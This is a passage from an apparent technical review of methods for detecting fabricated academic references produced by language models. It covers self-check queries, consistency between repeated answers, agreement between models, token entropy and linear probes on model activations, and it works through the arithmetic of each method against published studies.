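Ignorance alone would not produce these scores. A model that accepted 30% of the references at random would accept about 15 of the 50 valid ones and reject about 35 of the 50 invalid ones, for a total of 50 correct answers. The expected total is the same at any rate of random acceptance. If all the answers were usable, an average of 38 means that the models accepted invalid references more often than valid ones, about 27 of 50 compared with 15 of 50. Either something in the test must have led them to the wrong answer, or the scoring must have counted missing answers as wrong.

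Xu and colleagues do not explain how they scored unusable answers. In a separate experiment that asked the same models to generate references, about 9% of responses broke the required format. None of Claude Sonnet 4's did, so formatting problems are unlikely to explain its 27.

The choice of references is a more likely cause. Both groups came from Xu and colleagues' study of 56,381 papers from AI and security conferences. Their software compared 2.2 million references with online records and found 2,530 whose titles had no close match. Research assistants then searched for these by hand and found that 1,301 were valid and 739 were invalid. Xu and colleagues describe the answers in the judging test as manually verified, but they do not say how they picked the 50 valid references. If these came from the 1,301, they were real works that automated searches had failed to match, and a model may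 well have trouble recognising them too. If they came from the references that the software had passed, the software had checked only their titles, so some may have had a wrong year or venue, which the prompt told the model to reject.

Some invalid references are easy to mistake for valid ones. Sixteen papers in the study cite a real paper, *AugMix*, under the wrong title, and Google Scholar lists 220 citations of that version. A model that had often seen the wrong title in its training text might accept it. Of the 739 invalid references, 136 refer to real works but contain errors, though it is unclear how many of these were among the 50 in the test.

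Xu and colleagues had turned on online search and step-by-step reasoning, so this was not purely a test of memory either. They did not repeat the judging test without these features, but they did compare the two settings when models generated references. The share of fabricated references changed by less than one percentage point for nine of the 13 models, and rose from 43% to 59% for GPT-5. A working search tool should reduce fabrication considerably, so search may often not have run. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their settings, which went through a third-party service, may not have activated the companies' full search tools.

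Both this test and HALLMARK included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini accepted 95% of the correct references in HALLMARK but only 40% of the valid ones here. The average of its accuracy on correct references and its accuracy on false ones was 71% in HALLMARK and 32% here, and Llama's was 73% and 35%. HALLMARK's correct references were easier, since they came mainly from major machine-learning conferences and Kim and colleagues had confirmed each title in at least two databases. Because the models were the same, the difference must come largely from the references, the prompts and the search settings. Xu and colleagues' result is a good reason not to trust a chatbot's judgment of references that are hard to trace. But it is weak evidence about what the models remember, because it doesn't separate memory from the effects of search or of how the references were chosen.

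### How many flags are correct

Even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if few references are fabricated. If D is the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate and p the share of references that are fabricated, then

share of flags that are correct = D × p / (D × p + F × (1 − p)).

GPT-4 fabricated 47% of its titles in Agrawal and colleagues' study. Among 1,000 references with that share of fabrications, a check with Opus 4.7's September rates would flag 426 of the 470 fabricated references and 82 of the 530 real ones, so 84% of its flags would be correct. If only 2% of the references were fabricated, it would flag 18 of the 20 fabricated ones and 151 of the 980 real ones, so 11% of its flags would be correct.

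These figures assume that Opus's rates on HALLMARK, where many of the false references are altered records, also apply to references that a model fabricates when someone asks it for sources. With the rates measured in May, 90% of the flags would be correct in the first case and 18% in the second, but the check would miss a quarter of the fabrications.

People also rely on the references that a check passes. The table compares three models on both counts.

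| Model | Correct flags, 47% fabricated | Correct flags, 2% fabricated | Fabrications among passed references, 47% fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 16% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84% | 11% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 3% | 21% |

Gemini's flags are the most reliable, but if 47% of references are fabricated, a third of the ones it passes would be fabricated too. Opus would be a better choice for someone cleaning up a list of sources from a chatbot. A conference screening thousands of submissions might prefer Gemini, because staff have to investigate every flag. DeepSeek's flags add little in either setting, because they are right only slightly more often than flagging every reference would be (47% of the time for the chatbot's list and 2% for the submissions).

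Kim and colleagues use 2% as a realistic rate for conference papers but acknowledge that the evidence for it is loose. One of their sources is the company GPTZero, which found fabricated references in 53 of 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. That is 1.1% of papers, and the share of references must be much lower because each paper cites dozens of works. Xu and colleagues found 739 invalid references among 2.2 million, or about one in 3,000, though their method may have missed some and unpublished drafts may contain more. If one in 3,000 references were fabricated, only about one in 500 of Opus 4.7's flags would be correct.

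## Asking for details several times and comparing the answers

If a model answers "yes" in ten sessions when asked whether a work exists, the agreement proves little, because there are only two possible answers. Guessing is much less likely to produce agreement on a list of authors. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over 100 possible author lists will give the same list in two sessions only 1% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues used this difference to design a second self-check, called an indirect query. They ask the model who wrote the work, repeat the question in separate sessions and compare the answers. Matching lists suggest that the model remembers a real work, and conflicting lists suggest that it is making up the names each time.

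### Questioning witnesses separately

The idea comes from investigative interviewing, where the usual advice is to question people separately and ask open questions. Witnesses may all say yes if a detective asks whether the suspect was holding a gun in the right hand, but invented accounts are more likely to differ if each witness has to describe what the suspect was holding. *The inconsistent suspect* (Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag, 2013) reviews research on whether consistency distinguishes liars from truth-tellers, and separates four kinds of consistency: within one statement, between one person's statements, between members of a group, and between a statement and the evidence.

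The evidence on people is weaker than the advice suggests. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, an analysis of 52 studies with about 4,370 participants, found that liars were about as consistent as truth-tellers from one statement to the next (a difference of 0.05 standard deviations). Groups of liars and groups of truth-tellers differed by 0.39 standard deviations, but this was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Only contradictions with outside evidence reliably distinguished liars from truth-tellers, with a difference of 1.38 standard deviations. For references, outside evidence would come from a catalogue or search engine, so the test would no longer be a self-check.

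These findings may not apply to language models, though. A liar can remember a story and repeat it, but a model in a new session has no record of its earlier answer and has to generate the names again. The sessions must be separate because a model that can see its earlier answer may copy it. Even separate sessions are not independent, since they use the same parameters and share any false association between a title and an author.

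### How the score works

Agrawal and colleagues asked the model three times who wrote each title, at temperature 1, and told it to list only the names. They then gave the same model each pair of lists and asked how much the names overlapped, from 0 to 100%, ignoring small differences such as middle initials. The score is the average of these ratings. They had first tried comparing the names with ordinary text-matching software but found it inaccurate.

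One of their examples is a fabricated title, "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". When asked directly, the model answers that this paper exists. When asked who wrote it, the model gives three different answers:

- Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai
- Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff
- Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein

No name appears twice, so every pair has an overlap of 0 and the title scores 0. But the names are not random. Rao and Yehudayoff wrote a real book, *Communication Complexity and Applications*. If the model had named them every time, the fabricated survey would have scored 1.

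Real papers can also score low. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) had GPT-4.1 generate 100 computer science references. One was for a real paper, "Mega: Moving average equipped gated attention", and GPT-4.1 gave the correct first author, Ma, followed by invented co-authors. Suppose a model names three authors for this paper in each of three sessions, always Ma and two new co-authors. Any two lists share one of three names, so the score is about a third. It would be only a fifth if the model divided the number of shared names by the number of different names in both lists, which is five, and the rating prompt doesn't specify which method to use.

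A score of a third can also mean that two sessions gave identical lists and the other gave a completely different one. A score of 0 is also ambiguous, because Agrawal and colleagues assign an overlap of 0 whenever an answer is not a list of authors. A model that replies that it can't find the reference therefore gets the same score as one that invents three different lists.

### Direct, indirect and combined checks

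For GPT-4, the indirect query had an AUC of 0.878, about the same as the simplest direct query's 0.887. The indirect query beat the direct queries for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, but no check worked well for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama 2 models. A likely reason is that weaker models have memorized few authors, so they also produce conflicting author lists for real titles.

Agrawal and colleagues also averaged the indirect score with the mean score of the three direct queries. This average did better than either kind of query alone for GPT-4, ChatGPT and GPT-3, probably because the two kinds fail on different titles. A fabricated survey might get ten "yes" answers out of ten but no overlap between author lists, for a combined score of 0.5, while a famous textbook would score 1 on both. The average can't separate the fabricated survey from a real paper that also scores 0.5 because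 the model lists different authors each time.

For each of two models, Agrawal and colleagues list the indirect scores of 30 generated titles labelled real and 30 labelled fabricated.

| Titles | Score of 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, real | 2 | 9 | 19 |
| GPT-4, fabricated | 26 | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT, real | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| ChatGPT, fabricated | 23 | 6 | 1 |

For GPT-4, any agreement between the answers suggests that a title is real. Flagging only the titles that score 0 catches 26 of the 30 fabricated titles and wrongly flags 2 of the 30 real ones. Flagging everything below 0.5 catches just one more fabricated title but wrongly flags 9 real ones. The method works less well for ChatGPT, where flagging scores of 0 catches 23 fabricated titles and wrongly flags 8 real ones. The AUC on these small samples is 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.81 for ChatGPT, but GPT-4's AUC was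 lower over all 1,000 of its titles. Some labels are also wrong. One of the 26 GPT-4 titles counted as correctly flagged is the book on intellectual property law, which is real but which Bing failed to find and the indirect query also missed.

The indirect query used about 580 tokens per title on GPT-4, twice as many as ten answers to the simplest direct query. Running all the checks on GPT-4's 1,000 titles cost about $74 at May 2023 prices. Agrawal and colleagues called their methods "impractically expensive", although the longest direct query accounted for over 40% of the tokens.

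### Agreement on the wrong authors

GPT-4 fabricated the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and in all three sessions credited it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real textbook *Introduction to Operations Research*. In two of three sessions, it credited another fabricated title, "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", to John Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*. If the other session gave unrelated names, this title would score about a third, and a cut-off of 0.5 would catch it. The title credited to Hillier and Lieberman would get a perfect score, so no cut-off could catch it without also flagging every real title.

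A fabricated title that resembles a real one doesn't always score high. ChatGPT's "Web Application Security: From Concept to Practice" scored 0, although a work called *Web Application Security* exists. Conversely, GPT-4's "Digital Decisions: The Intersection of e-Government and American Federalism" scored 0.78, even though Agrawal and colleagues found no real title close to it. The subject alone may make one author much more likely than any other.

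The one fabricated GPT-4 title with a perfect score was "Enterprise Modeling: Tackling Business Challenges with the 4EM Approach". A 2014 book has the same title except that the last word is "Method". GPT-4 had probably remembered this book and got one word wrong, so its consistent answers about the authors may well have been correct.

Some simple mathematics explains both kinds of error. Suppose a model gives the first possible author list with probability p₁, the second with probability p₂ and so on, and that any two different lists have no names in common. Then

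expected score = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If a model names Hillier and Lieberman 95% of the time, the expected score is at least 0.95², or 0.90, whether or not the work exists. The score measures how concentrated the model's guesses are. Memory of a real work concentrates them, but so does a strong association between a phrase and a famous author. *SAC3* (2023) makes the same objection to consistency checks in general. In one of its examples, ChatGPT consistently gave the wrong answer when asked whether pi is smaller than 3.2.

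The formula also shows how a real paper can fail the check. Suppose a model names a real paper's authors correctly half the time, and each wrong list it gives is different. The expected score is only 0.25. With three sessions, the paper scores 1 in 12.5% of cases, a third in 37.5%, and 0, the lowest possible score, in the remaining 50%. With more sessions, the score would vary less, but its average would still be 0.25.

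Some real works in the sample have no ordinary authors to remember. ChatGPT scored 0.61 on a web accessibility standard and 0.25 on the proceedings of a conference. Court cases may raise similar problems. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models factual questions about randomly chosen real cases from US federal courts. GPT-4 answered wrongly 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. If the wrong answers vary between sessions, comparing answers to indirect queries would flag many real cases as fabricated.

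Dahl and colleagues also used repeated answers, but only to estimate a minimum error rate. On harder questions about a case, they sampled two answers and looked for a contradiction, which means that at least one answer is wrong. The true error rate may be higher, since a model can repeat the same mistake. When a model gives two contradictory author lists for a reference, at least one list is wrong, but the work may still exist.

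### Real papers with invented co-authors

Newer models still often name a real paper's first author correctly and invent the co-authors. This was the usual author-list error in the biomedical test that Topaz and colleagues published in September 2026. GPT-5.5 gave correct author lists for 68.4% of its verifiable references, GPT-4o for 29.8% and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 21.6%. All these references had a real title and a matching identifier, so the models clearly had information about the papers.

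An indirect query could still flag many of them as fabricated. If a model lists five authors and only the first stays the same across answers, the overlap is 20%, below most cut-offs. Topaz and colleagues checked each list against the real one but did not report whether the same invented co-authors came up again. If those co-authors did recur, the overlap would be high and the paper would pass despite the wrong author list.

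Niimi's results suggest that a model can correctly list all of a paper's authors only if the paper is very well known. The more citations a real paper had on Google Scholar, the more often GPT-4.1 got its title and first author right, and this improvement began at fairly low counts. Co-authors, however, were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations. From 1,248 citations upwards, some references were nearly perfect, including one with twelve authors, though others still had errors. Most papers have far fewer citations, since the median in Zhong and colleagues' collection was 7. An indirect query that compares full author lists may therefore work well for famous papers and poorly for most others.

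Comparing only the first authors would avoid this problem. The Mega paper in the example above would then score 1 instead of a third. But a fabricated title would also score 1 if the model always named the same first author, and the title credited to Tukey in two sessions would be no easier to catch.

Agrawal and colleagues also suggest asking for the year or the venue, but they note that a paper may appear as a preprint, at a conference and in a journal, so two different answers can both be right. The year may also be too easy to guess. GPT-4.1 was no better at giving the year for highly cited papers than for others, and Niimi takes this as a sign that it usually guesses from when the topic was popular. A model could make the same guess about a fabricated paper in every session. A good question is about a detail that the model remembers for real works but can't guess for invented ones. Of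 the details Niimi tested, the first author probably comes closest to this.

His study also contains a case like the Hillier and Lieberman one. GPT-4.1 produced "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", credited to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. Goodfellow wrote two famous papers with almost identical titles, "Generative Adversarial Nets" and "Generative Adversarial Networks", but neither has that subtitle. Niimi counts this as a partly correct reference to the second paper. Judged by title alone, the reference is fabricated, but it might well pass an indirect query because the model strongly associates the opening words with Goodfellow.

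### Repeating the whole request

An indirect query starts from a title. A simpler approach is to ask the model for the whole list of references again and see which titles reappear. This is still a self-check, because it uses only one model, but it tests what the model recalls rather than how it responds to a given title. It therefore can't be used on a bibliography that already exists.

Xu and colleagues measured how often titles recurred when they gave 13 models the same request several times. They define stability as

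stability = 1 − (number of different titles ÷ total number of titles).

If a model lists titles A, B and C in one run and A, B and D in the next, the six titles include four distinct ones, which gives a stability of 0.33. Xu and colleagues calculated stability separately for valid and fabricated references. The table shows six of the 13 models.

| Model | Valid references | Fabricated references |
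|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Phi-4 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Valid references were more stable than fabricated ones for all 13 models. The stability scores look low partly because of the formula. A model that gave the same list every time would score only 0.75 over four runs and 0.92 over twelve, the smallest and largest numbers of runs Xu and colleagues used, although they describe a stability of 1 as perfect consistency. A stability of 0.58 means that each title appeared about 2.4 times on average, and 0.23 means about 1.3 times. GPT-5's valid titles appeared about twice each, and its fabricated ones rarely reappeared.

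Some of the repeated titles may have come from the prompt rather than from memory. Xu and colleagues included example papers in their prompts, and found that Grok 4 had made most of its references on artificial intelligence by combining parts of those examples. The most frequently repeated valid titles include classics such as "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", but also highly specialised ones such as "Green Traffic Engineering for Satellite Networks Using Segment Routing Flexible Algorithm". If the models copied some of these from the prompt, valid references would look more stable than they are.

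Naser used repetition to filter out fabricated references. He ran each prompt three times on each of ten models and compared the titles that appeared in only one run with those that appeared in two or three. Of the titles that recurred, 88.9% matched a real work, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared once.

The gap between titles that recurred and those that appeared once is probably smaller than it looks. Of the references that scored below Naser's cut-off of 80 for a confirmed match, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, and 71 of the 75 references in that range checked by web search were real. A model that has memorized a paper imperfectly may word its title differently each time, so the title neither recurs nor counts as a match. If the same proportions hold for both groups, about 68% of the titles that appeared once refer to real works, as do about 95% of those that recurred. Repetition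 would still be good evidence that a reference is real, but a lack of repetition would be much weaker evidence that it is fabricated.

A real title can also fail to recur because the model knows too many others. Suppose a model remembers 100 papers on a topic equally well and lists ten at random in each run. A paper from the first list has a 10% chance of appearing in each later list, so its chance of appearing in at least one of two more lists is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The filter would discard 81% of the references, even though they are all real. An indirect query would avoid this problem because it covers one title at a time.

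### Agreement between models

Naser also counted how many of his ten models named each title.

| Models naming the title | Share matching a real work |
|---|---|
| One | 16.5% |
| Two | 87.4% |
| Three | 91.8% |
| Four | 92.1% |
| Five or more | 97% |

Of all the titles named by three or more models, 95.6% matched a real work. Someone who needs a short list of references that are likely to be real could ask several models and keep only the titles that at least three of them name, though using a search engine would be more direct.

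Agreement between models is outside evidence, so it doesn't test whether the model that wrote a reference can tell if the reference is fabricated. If GPT-5-mini names a paper and two other models name it too, the paper is probably real, but GPT-5-mini may still have been unable to tell it from a fabrication. The other models serve as a small and unreliable catalogue. Filtering by agreement can also discard a real but obscure paper that only GPT-5-mini remembers, even if GPT-5-mini names its authors correctly every time.

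The models are not independent sources either. For each pair of models, Naser divided the number of titles both named by the number of different titles named by at least one of them. Most pairs scored between 0.15 and 0.25, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano scored 0.54 and the two Llama 4 models 0.31. Agreement between models from the same company is therefore weaker evidence that a reference is real than agreement between unrelated models. Models from different companies may still have learned the same mistake from the same text. The wrong title for *AugMix* that Xu and colleagues found in sixteen papers could pass a test of agreement between models, and it could also pass an indirect query if the model had learned the real authors along with it.

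## Reading token probabilities and activations

The checks so far use only the text that a model produces. Anyone who runs the model can also record the probabilities it computes for each next token and the activations it computes them from. Both are available while the model writes the reference, so a check that uses them does not need a follow-up question.

### Entropy, perplexity and semantic entropy

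A model's next-token probabilities spread out when training has given it little support for what it is writing, according to *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026). Token entropy measures this spread. If p(v) is the probability of token v at a given step, then

token entropy = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and 4.6 if a hundred tokens are equally likely.

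Perplexity depends only on the token that the program actually picked:

token perplexity = 1 / p(picked token).

Perplexity more often describes a whole text, but the token version can locate a single doubtful word.

GPT-4 got the title of the enterprise modelling book almost right, but ended it with "Approach" instead of "Method". If a model had written everything except the last word, and gave "Method" a probability of 60% and "Approach" 40%, the entropy at that step would be 0.67 whichever word came next, because the model computes the probabilities before the program picks a token. The perplexity would be 1.7 for "Method" and 2.5 for "Approach". Entropy can therefore show that the last word is doubtful, but not whether the title is correct, and perplexity differs only slightly between the two outcomes.

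Most tokens in a reference are predictable even when the work does not exist. In a list of operations research authors, "Hillier" is nearly certain to follow "Frederick". The detector *HaluNet* (2025) combines several internal signals partly because uncertainty may appear in only a few tokens of an answer, and an average would dilute it. If nine tokens of a title have an entropy of 0.1 and one has 2.0, the average is only 0.29. Using the maximum avoids this dilution, but it makes long real titles more likely to be flagged as fabricated, since they have more chances to contain one uncertain token.

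Token entropy also rises when a model hesitates between two ways of writing the same thing, such as "NeurIPS" and the conference's full name. Semantic entropy is meant to ignore such differences. The researcher samples several continuations from the same point in the text, groups the ones that mean the same, and computes

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the share of samples in group c. With ten samples, the result is 0 if they all agree, 0.90 if they split into groups of six, three and one, and 2.30 if they all differ. Like an indirect query, it measures how concentrated the model's answers are. Grouping by meaning suits venues better than titles, though. The versions of the enterprise modelling book ending in "Method" and "Approach" might well land in the same group, although only one of them exists.

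### Unsure of a real title, sure of a fabricated one

A model may be uncertain about a real title because it has memorized only part of the wording, which is likely for any paper that is not highly cited. Of the references that Naser labelled hallucinated, 31% looked like corrupted versions of real titles and only 6% resembled nothing in his databases. A partly memorized title should produce high entropy at the missing words, whether or not the model then generates them correctly.

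Entropy can also be high because the model could produce many real titles, a problem that also affects repeated requests. Ten samples taken from just before the title could give ten different real papers and a semantic entropy of 2.30, the same as ten different fabrications would. The first author's name is a better place to measure entropy, because only one name is correct once the title is fixed.

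Low entropy doesn't guarantee that a reference is real, either. A fabricated title such as "A survey on [topic]" may consist entirely of likely tokens. GPT-4 credited a fabricated operations research textbook to Hillier and Lieberman in every session, so its entropy at the authors' names was probably low too.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report that entropy is misleading for citations in general, because models wrote fabricated references with lower entropy than real ones. They say this is because a string like "Smith et al., 2024" is easy to produce, while real details have to be retrieved. They tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 200 questions, half of them answerable and half about fictional or unknowable things. Overall, entropy separated the two kinds of question with an AUC of 0.76.

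The evidence for this reversal is thin. Only 25 of the questions concerned citations, all in a category of fabricated ones, so it is unclear which real references Mason and Anand compared them with. They also give no separate AUC for citations. A second experiment, in which a checker verified the answers that looked most doubtful and replaced any fabrications with an abstention, offers some indirect support. If entropy misleads on citations, looking them up in a catalogue instead of relying on entropy should help. The lookup raised overall accuracy from 90.2% to 91.8% when the checker could verify 30% of the answers, but lowered it from 81.7% to 81.1% when the checker could verify only 10%.

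Access is also a problem. Mason and Anand note that companies typically release only the text of their frontier models' answers. Some services do show the five most likely tokens at each step. Entropy computed from those tokens' probabilities had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.88 on five more models, with up to 671 billion parameters.

### How a linear probe works

At each layer of a model, every token has its own list of activations, usually thousands of numbers long. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

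p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Suppose a token had only two activations, 2 and 1, and the probe had weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −1. The sum would be 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the probe would give a 73% probability that the token belongs to a fabrication.

The weights come from labelled examples. For each token, training computes a penalty of −log p if the token belongs to a fabrication and −log(1 − p) if it does not. In the example, these penalties are 0.31 and 1.31. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to reduce the total penalty, and leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then runs the probe on examples not used in training and computes an AUC from its scores.

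Researchers often prefer a linear probe to a more powerful classifier because the probe can only weight and add numbers that the model has already computed. If the probe works, the model's activations already contained the information in a simple form. A more powerful classifier might compute part of the answer itself.

### Probes for fabricated details in long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag fabricated names, dates, citations and other specific details, which they call entities. They started from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts that ask for long factual answers, and wrote LongFact++, which is about ten times larger. LongFact++ includes about 1,000 prompts that ask for references throughout the text and 500 about landmark court cases.

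Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, picked out the entities in the models' answers and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as hallucinated, so an obscure real paper that the search failed to confirm would count as a fabrication. An entity also had to be correct in its context, so a real author attached to the wrong paper would count as hallucinated.

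The probe reads activations from a layer about 95% of the way through the model and scores every token. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, and a probe trained to score every token highly would also flag "born". Training therefore begins by penalising errors on every token and gradually shifts to penalising errors only in each entity's highest score.

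Obeso and colleagues also trained an adapted probe, which adds small trainable components (LoRA adapters) to the layers below it. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B on 1,000 test prompts from each set. About a quarter of the LongFact++ test prompts ask for citations. The last column shows the detection rate when the false-alarm rate is 10%.

| Check | AUC, LongFact | AUC, LongFact++ | Detection rate, LongFact++ |
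|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.73 | 34% |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.74 | 37% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.68 | 29% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.89 | 70% |
| Adapted probe | 0.90 | 0.93 | 78% |

Both probes did far better than the three uncertainty measures. Entropy did about as well on the prompts that include citations as on the others, so there is no sign here of the strong reversal that Mason and Anand describe. However, the total could hide a reversal limited to citations.

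These figures cover every kind of entity, and Obeso and colleagues give no separate figure for references. They print 50 randomly chosen entities, five of which are parts of academic references, such as "Fama, 1970" and "Psychological Science, 19(11), 1172-1178". The others include a height in metres, a bachelor's degree and Justice Scalia. The probe may also score one reference's authors, journal and pages as separate entities, and the method does not combine those scores to judge whether the work exists. The probes did about equally well on all the standard types of entity that Obeso and colleagues compared, such as people, dates and organisations. References were not one of those types, but the result makes it less likely that the probes do much worse on them.

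The labels contain many errors. A person who checked 50 of them by web search agreed with 84%. In a second test, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, and the labelling process caught 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. A rule proved by Menon and colleagues implies that even a perfect probe would have a measured AUC of only 0.84 if 16% of the labels in each group were wrong at random. The adapted probe scored higher, at 0.90. The sample of 50 may overstate the error rate. The errors may also not be random, because the details that a web search fails to confirm tend to be obscure, and the model has probably retained little about them. In that case, part of the probe's score comes from matching wrong labels, and its true AUC is lower than 0.90.

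The linear probe is better evidence about what an ordinary model computes, because the adapters change the model. With the settings used in most experiments, the adapters lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 70.9% to 67.4%. A stronger penalty on changes to the model's output raised the score to 71.2% and left the AUC at about 0.89.

### Asking and probing the same model

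Obeso and colleagues then tested whether the model could report its own fabrications, which would make a probe unnecessary. From the model's answers, they picked sentences whose labelled entities were either all supported or all hallucinated. They quoted each sentence back to the model in the same conversation and asked whether it contained a hallucination, yes or no. This worked best of the several ways of asking they tried.

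The models' replies had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.89 on short answers to trivia questions, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on sentences from long answers. Llama 3.3 70B did substantially better than Llama 3.1 8B. Obeso and colleagues also ran the adapted probes on whole sentences, and concluded that reading internal representations is the better approach for long texts.

The probes had an advantage because they had trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the models answering the question had not. To remove this advantage, Obeso and colleagues trained the models to answer the question, using the same kind of adapters and labels. The answers improved only marginally, which suggests that lack of practice does not explain most of the gap. A different form of training, such as one with written reasoning, might have helped more.

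*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a similar gap on a related task, judging whether an answer is faithful to a supplied source document. Linear probes on four models had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.89. When the same models gave their verdicts in words, the Qwen models scored between 0.66 and 0.73, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.42, worse than guessing. This shows that a model's activations can hold much more usable information than its stated verdict, although the task doesn't involve remembering whether a work exists.

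The gap may be smaller for references than Obeso and colleagues found it to be for long answers. A reference is short and self-contained, more like a trivia answer, while a sentence from a long answer can contain several claims and depend on what came before. GPT-4's AUC of 0.887 in Agrawal and colleagues' test, where each question concerned one title, is close to the top of the trivia range.

### Separate probes for each field

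Chen and colleagues trained probes specifically for references. They used some of the references they had labelled field by field and the activations of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the most accurate of their nine models. They put tags around the title, authors, venue, year and DOI of each reference, always in that order, and fed the text back through the model. The activations therefore come from rereading a finished reference rather than writing it.

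Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each field at each layer. The title probes were trained only on activations from the title's tokens, labelled by whether the title was correct, and the probes for other fields worked the same way. Chen and colleagues balanced the correct and incorrect examples and split the data by topic, so that all references on, say, graph neural networks were either in the 80% used for training or in the 20% used for testing. Otherwise a probe could have done well by learning which topics the model is reliable on.

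All five probes worked well, but at different depths in the model.

| Field | AUC | Best layer out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 0.935 | 46 |
| Title | 0.888 | 64 |
| DOI | about 0.88 | 48 |
| Year | 0.830 | 2 |
| Venue | about 0.82 | 4 |

The author probe has the highest AUC, even though models get authors wrong more often than any other field. This may be partly because the title comes before the authors. A token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it, so the model can relate the names to the title when it processes the names, but has only the title when it processes the title. The title probe is the relevant one for checking whether a work exists.

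The year probe seems to rely on the year itself rather than on memory of the work. It does best at layer 2, where the activations still mostly reflect the tokens themselves, and gets worse with depth. Xu and colleagues had 13 models generate references, and 28% of those dated 2000 were fabricated, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. A probe that rated references with recent years as more likely to be fabricated would therefore do well without any information about the particular paper.

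The same doubt applies more weakly to the other fields. Even at its worst layer, the author probe had an AUC of 0.892, so the middle layers added only about 0.04. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with a classifier that uses only the text. Such a comparison would show how much of that 0.892 comes from the wording of the names.

### Evidence against a single marker of fabrication

Chen and colleagues tested whether the model has one internal marker for "this reference is fabricated" by running each field's probe on every other field. If it did, a probe that found the marker in the title should also find it in the authors' names. The AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 within a field but only from 0.46 to 0.59 across fields, which is close to guessing.

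Some loss is unavoidable because a reference can have a correct title and the wrong authors, but this cannot explain a drop this large. When asked for 15 references, this model got 40.2% of titles and 13.1% of author lists right. Suppose the title probe had found a perfect marker for nonexistent titles, that the marker were also present at the authors' names, and that author lists were right only when titles were. The marker would then correctly rank every reference with the right authors above the 69% of wrong-author references that have a wrong title, and would tie them with the other 31%. Its AUC on authors would be about 0.84 (0.69 + 0.31/2), whereas the best AUC across any two fields was 0.59.

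This is compatible with Obeso and colleagues' finding that one linear probe works for people, dates and organisations alike, because they trained on a mixture of entities and a single probe can detect several separate markers. Suppose one activation is high at titles that do not exist, and another is high at authors' names that are wrong. A probe trained only on titles would learn to use the first activation and fail on authors' names, while a probe trained on both fields would use both activations and work on both.

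Chen and colleagues' result doesn't rule out a weak general marker either. A probe trained on titles learns whatever best predicts title errors, so it may not use a general marker if more specific signals work better. A stricter test would train one probe on four of the fields and try it on the fifth.

The separation also varies between models. When Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on Mistral-Small-24B, the probes again worked well within each reference field, but they transferred to other fields noticeably better than in Qwen. Both tests used only computer science topics. Qwen, at least, appears to represent wrong titles and wrong authors differently, so a check built on its activations needs labelled examples of each kind of error.

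### Confidence or probes

Probes need labelled examples and access to the model's internals, so they are worth using only if they outperform the output probabilities. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found that probes usually did not. They gave seven open models 500 trivia questions and compared probes with a simple confidence score, the product of the answer's token probabilities, adjusted for length.

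| Model | Parameters | Probe AUC | Confidence AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better on five of the seven models, and the gap was widest for the two largest. (Roy and colleagues' text puts the gap for Pythia-6.9B at 0.157, but their own table gives 0.101.)

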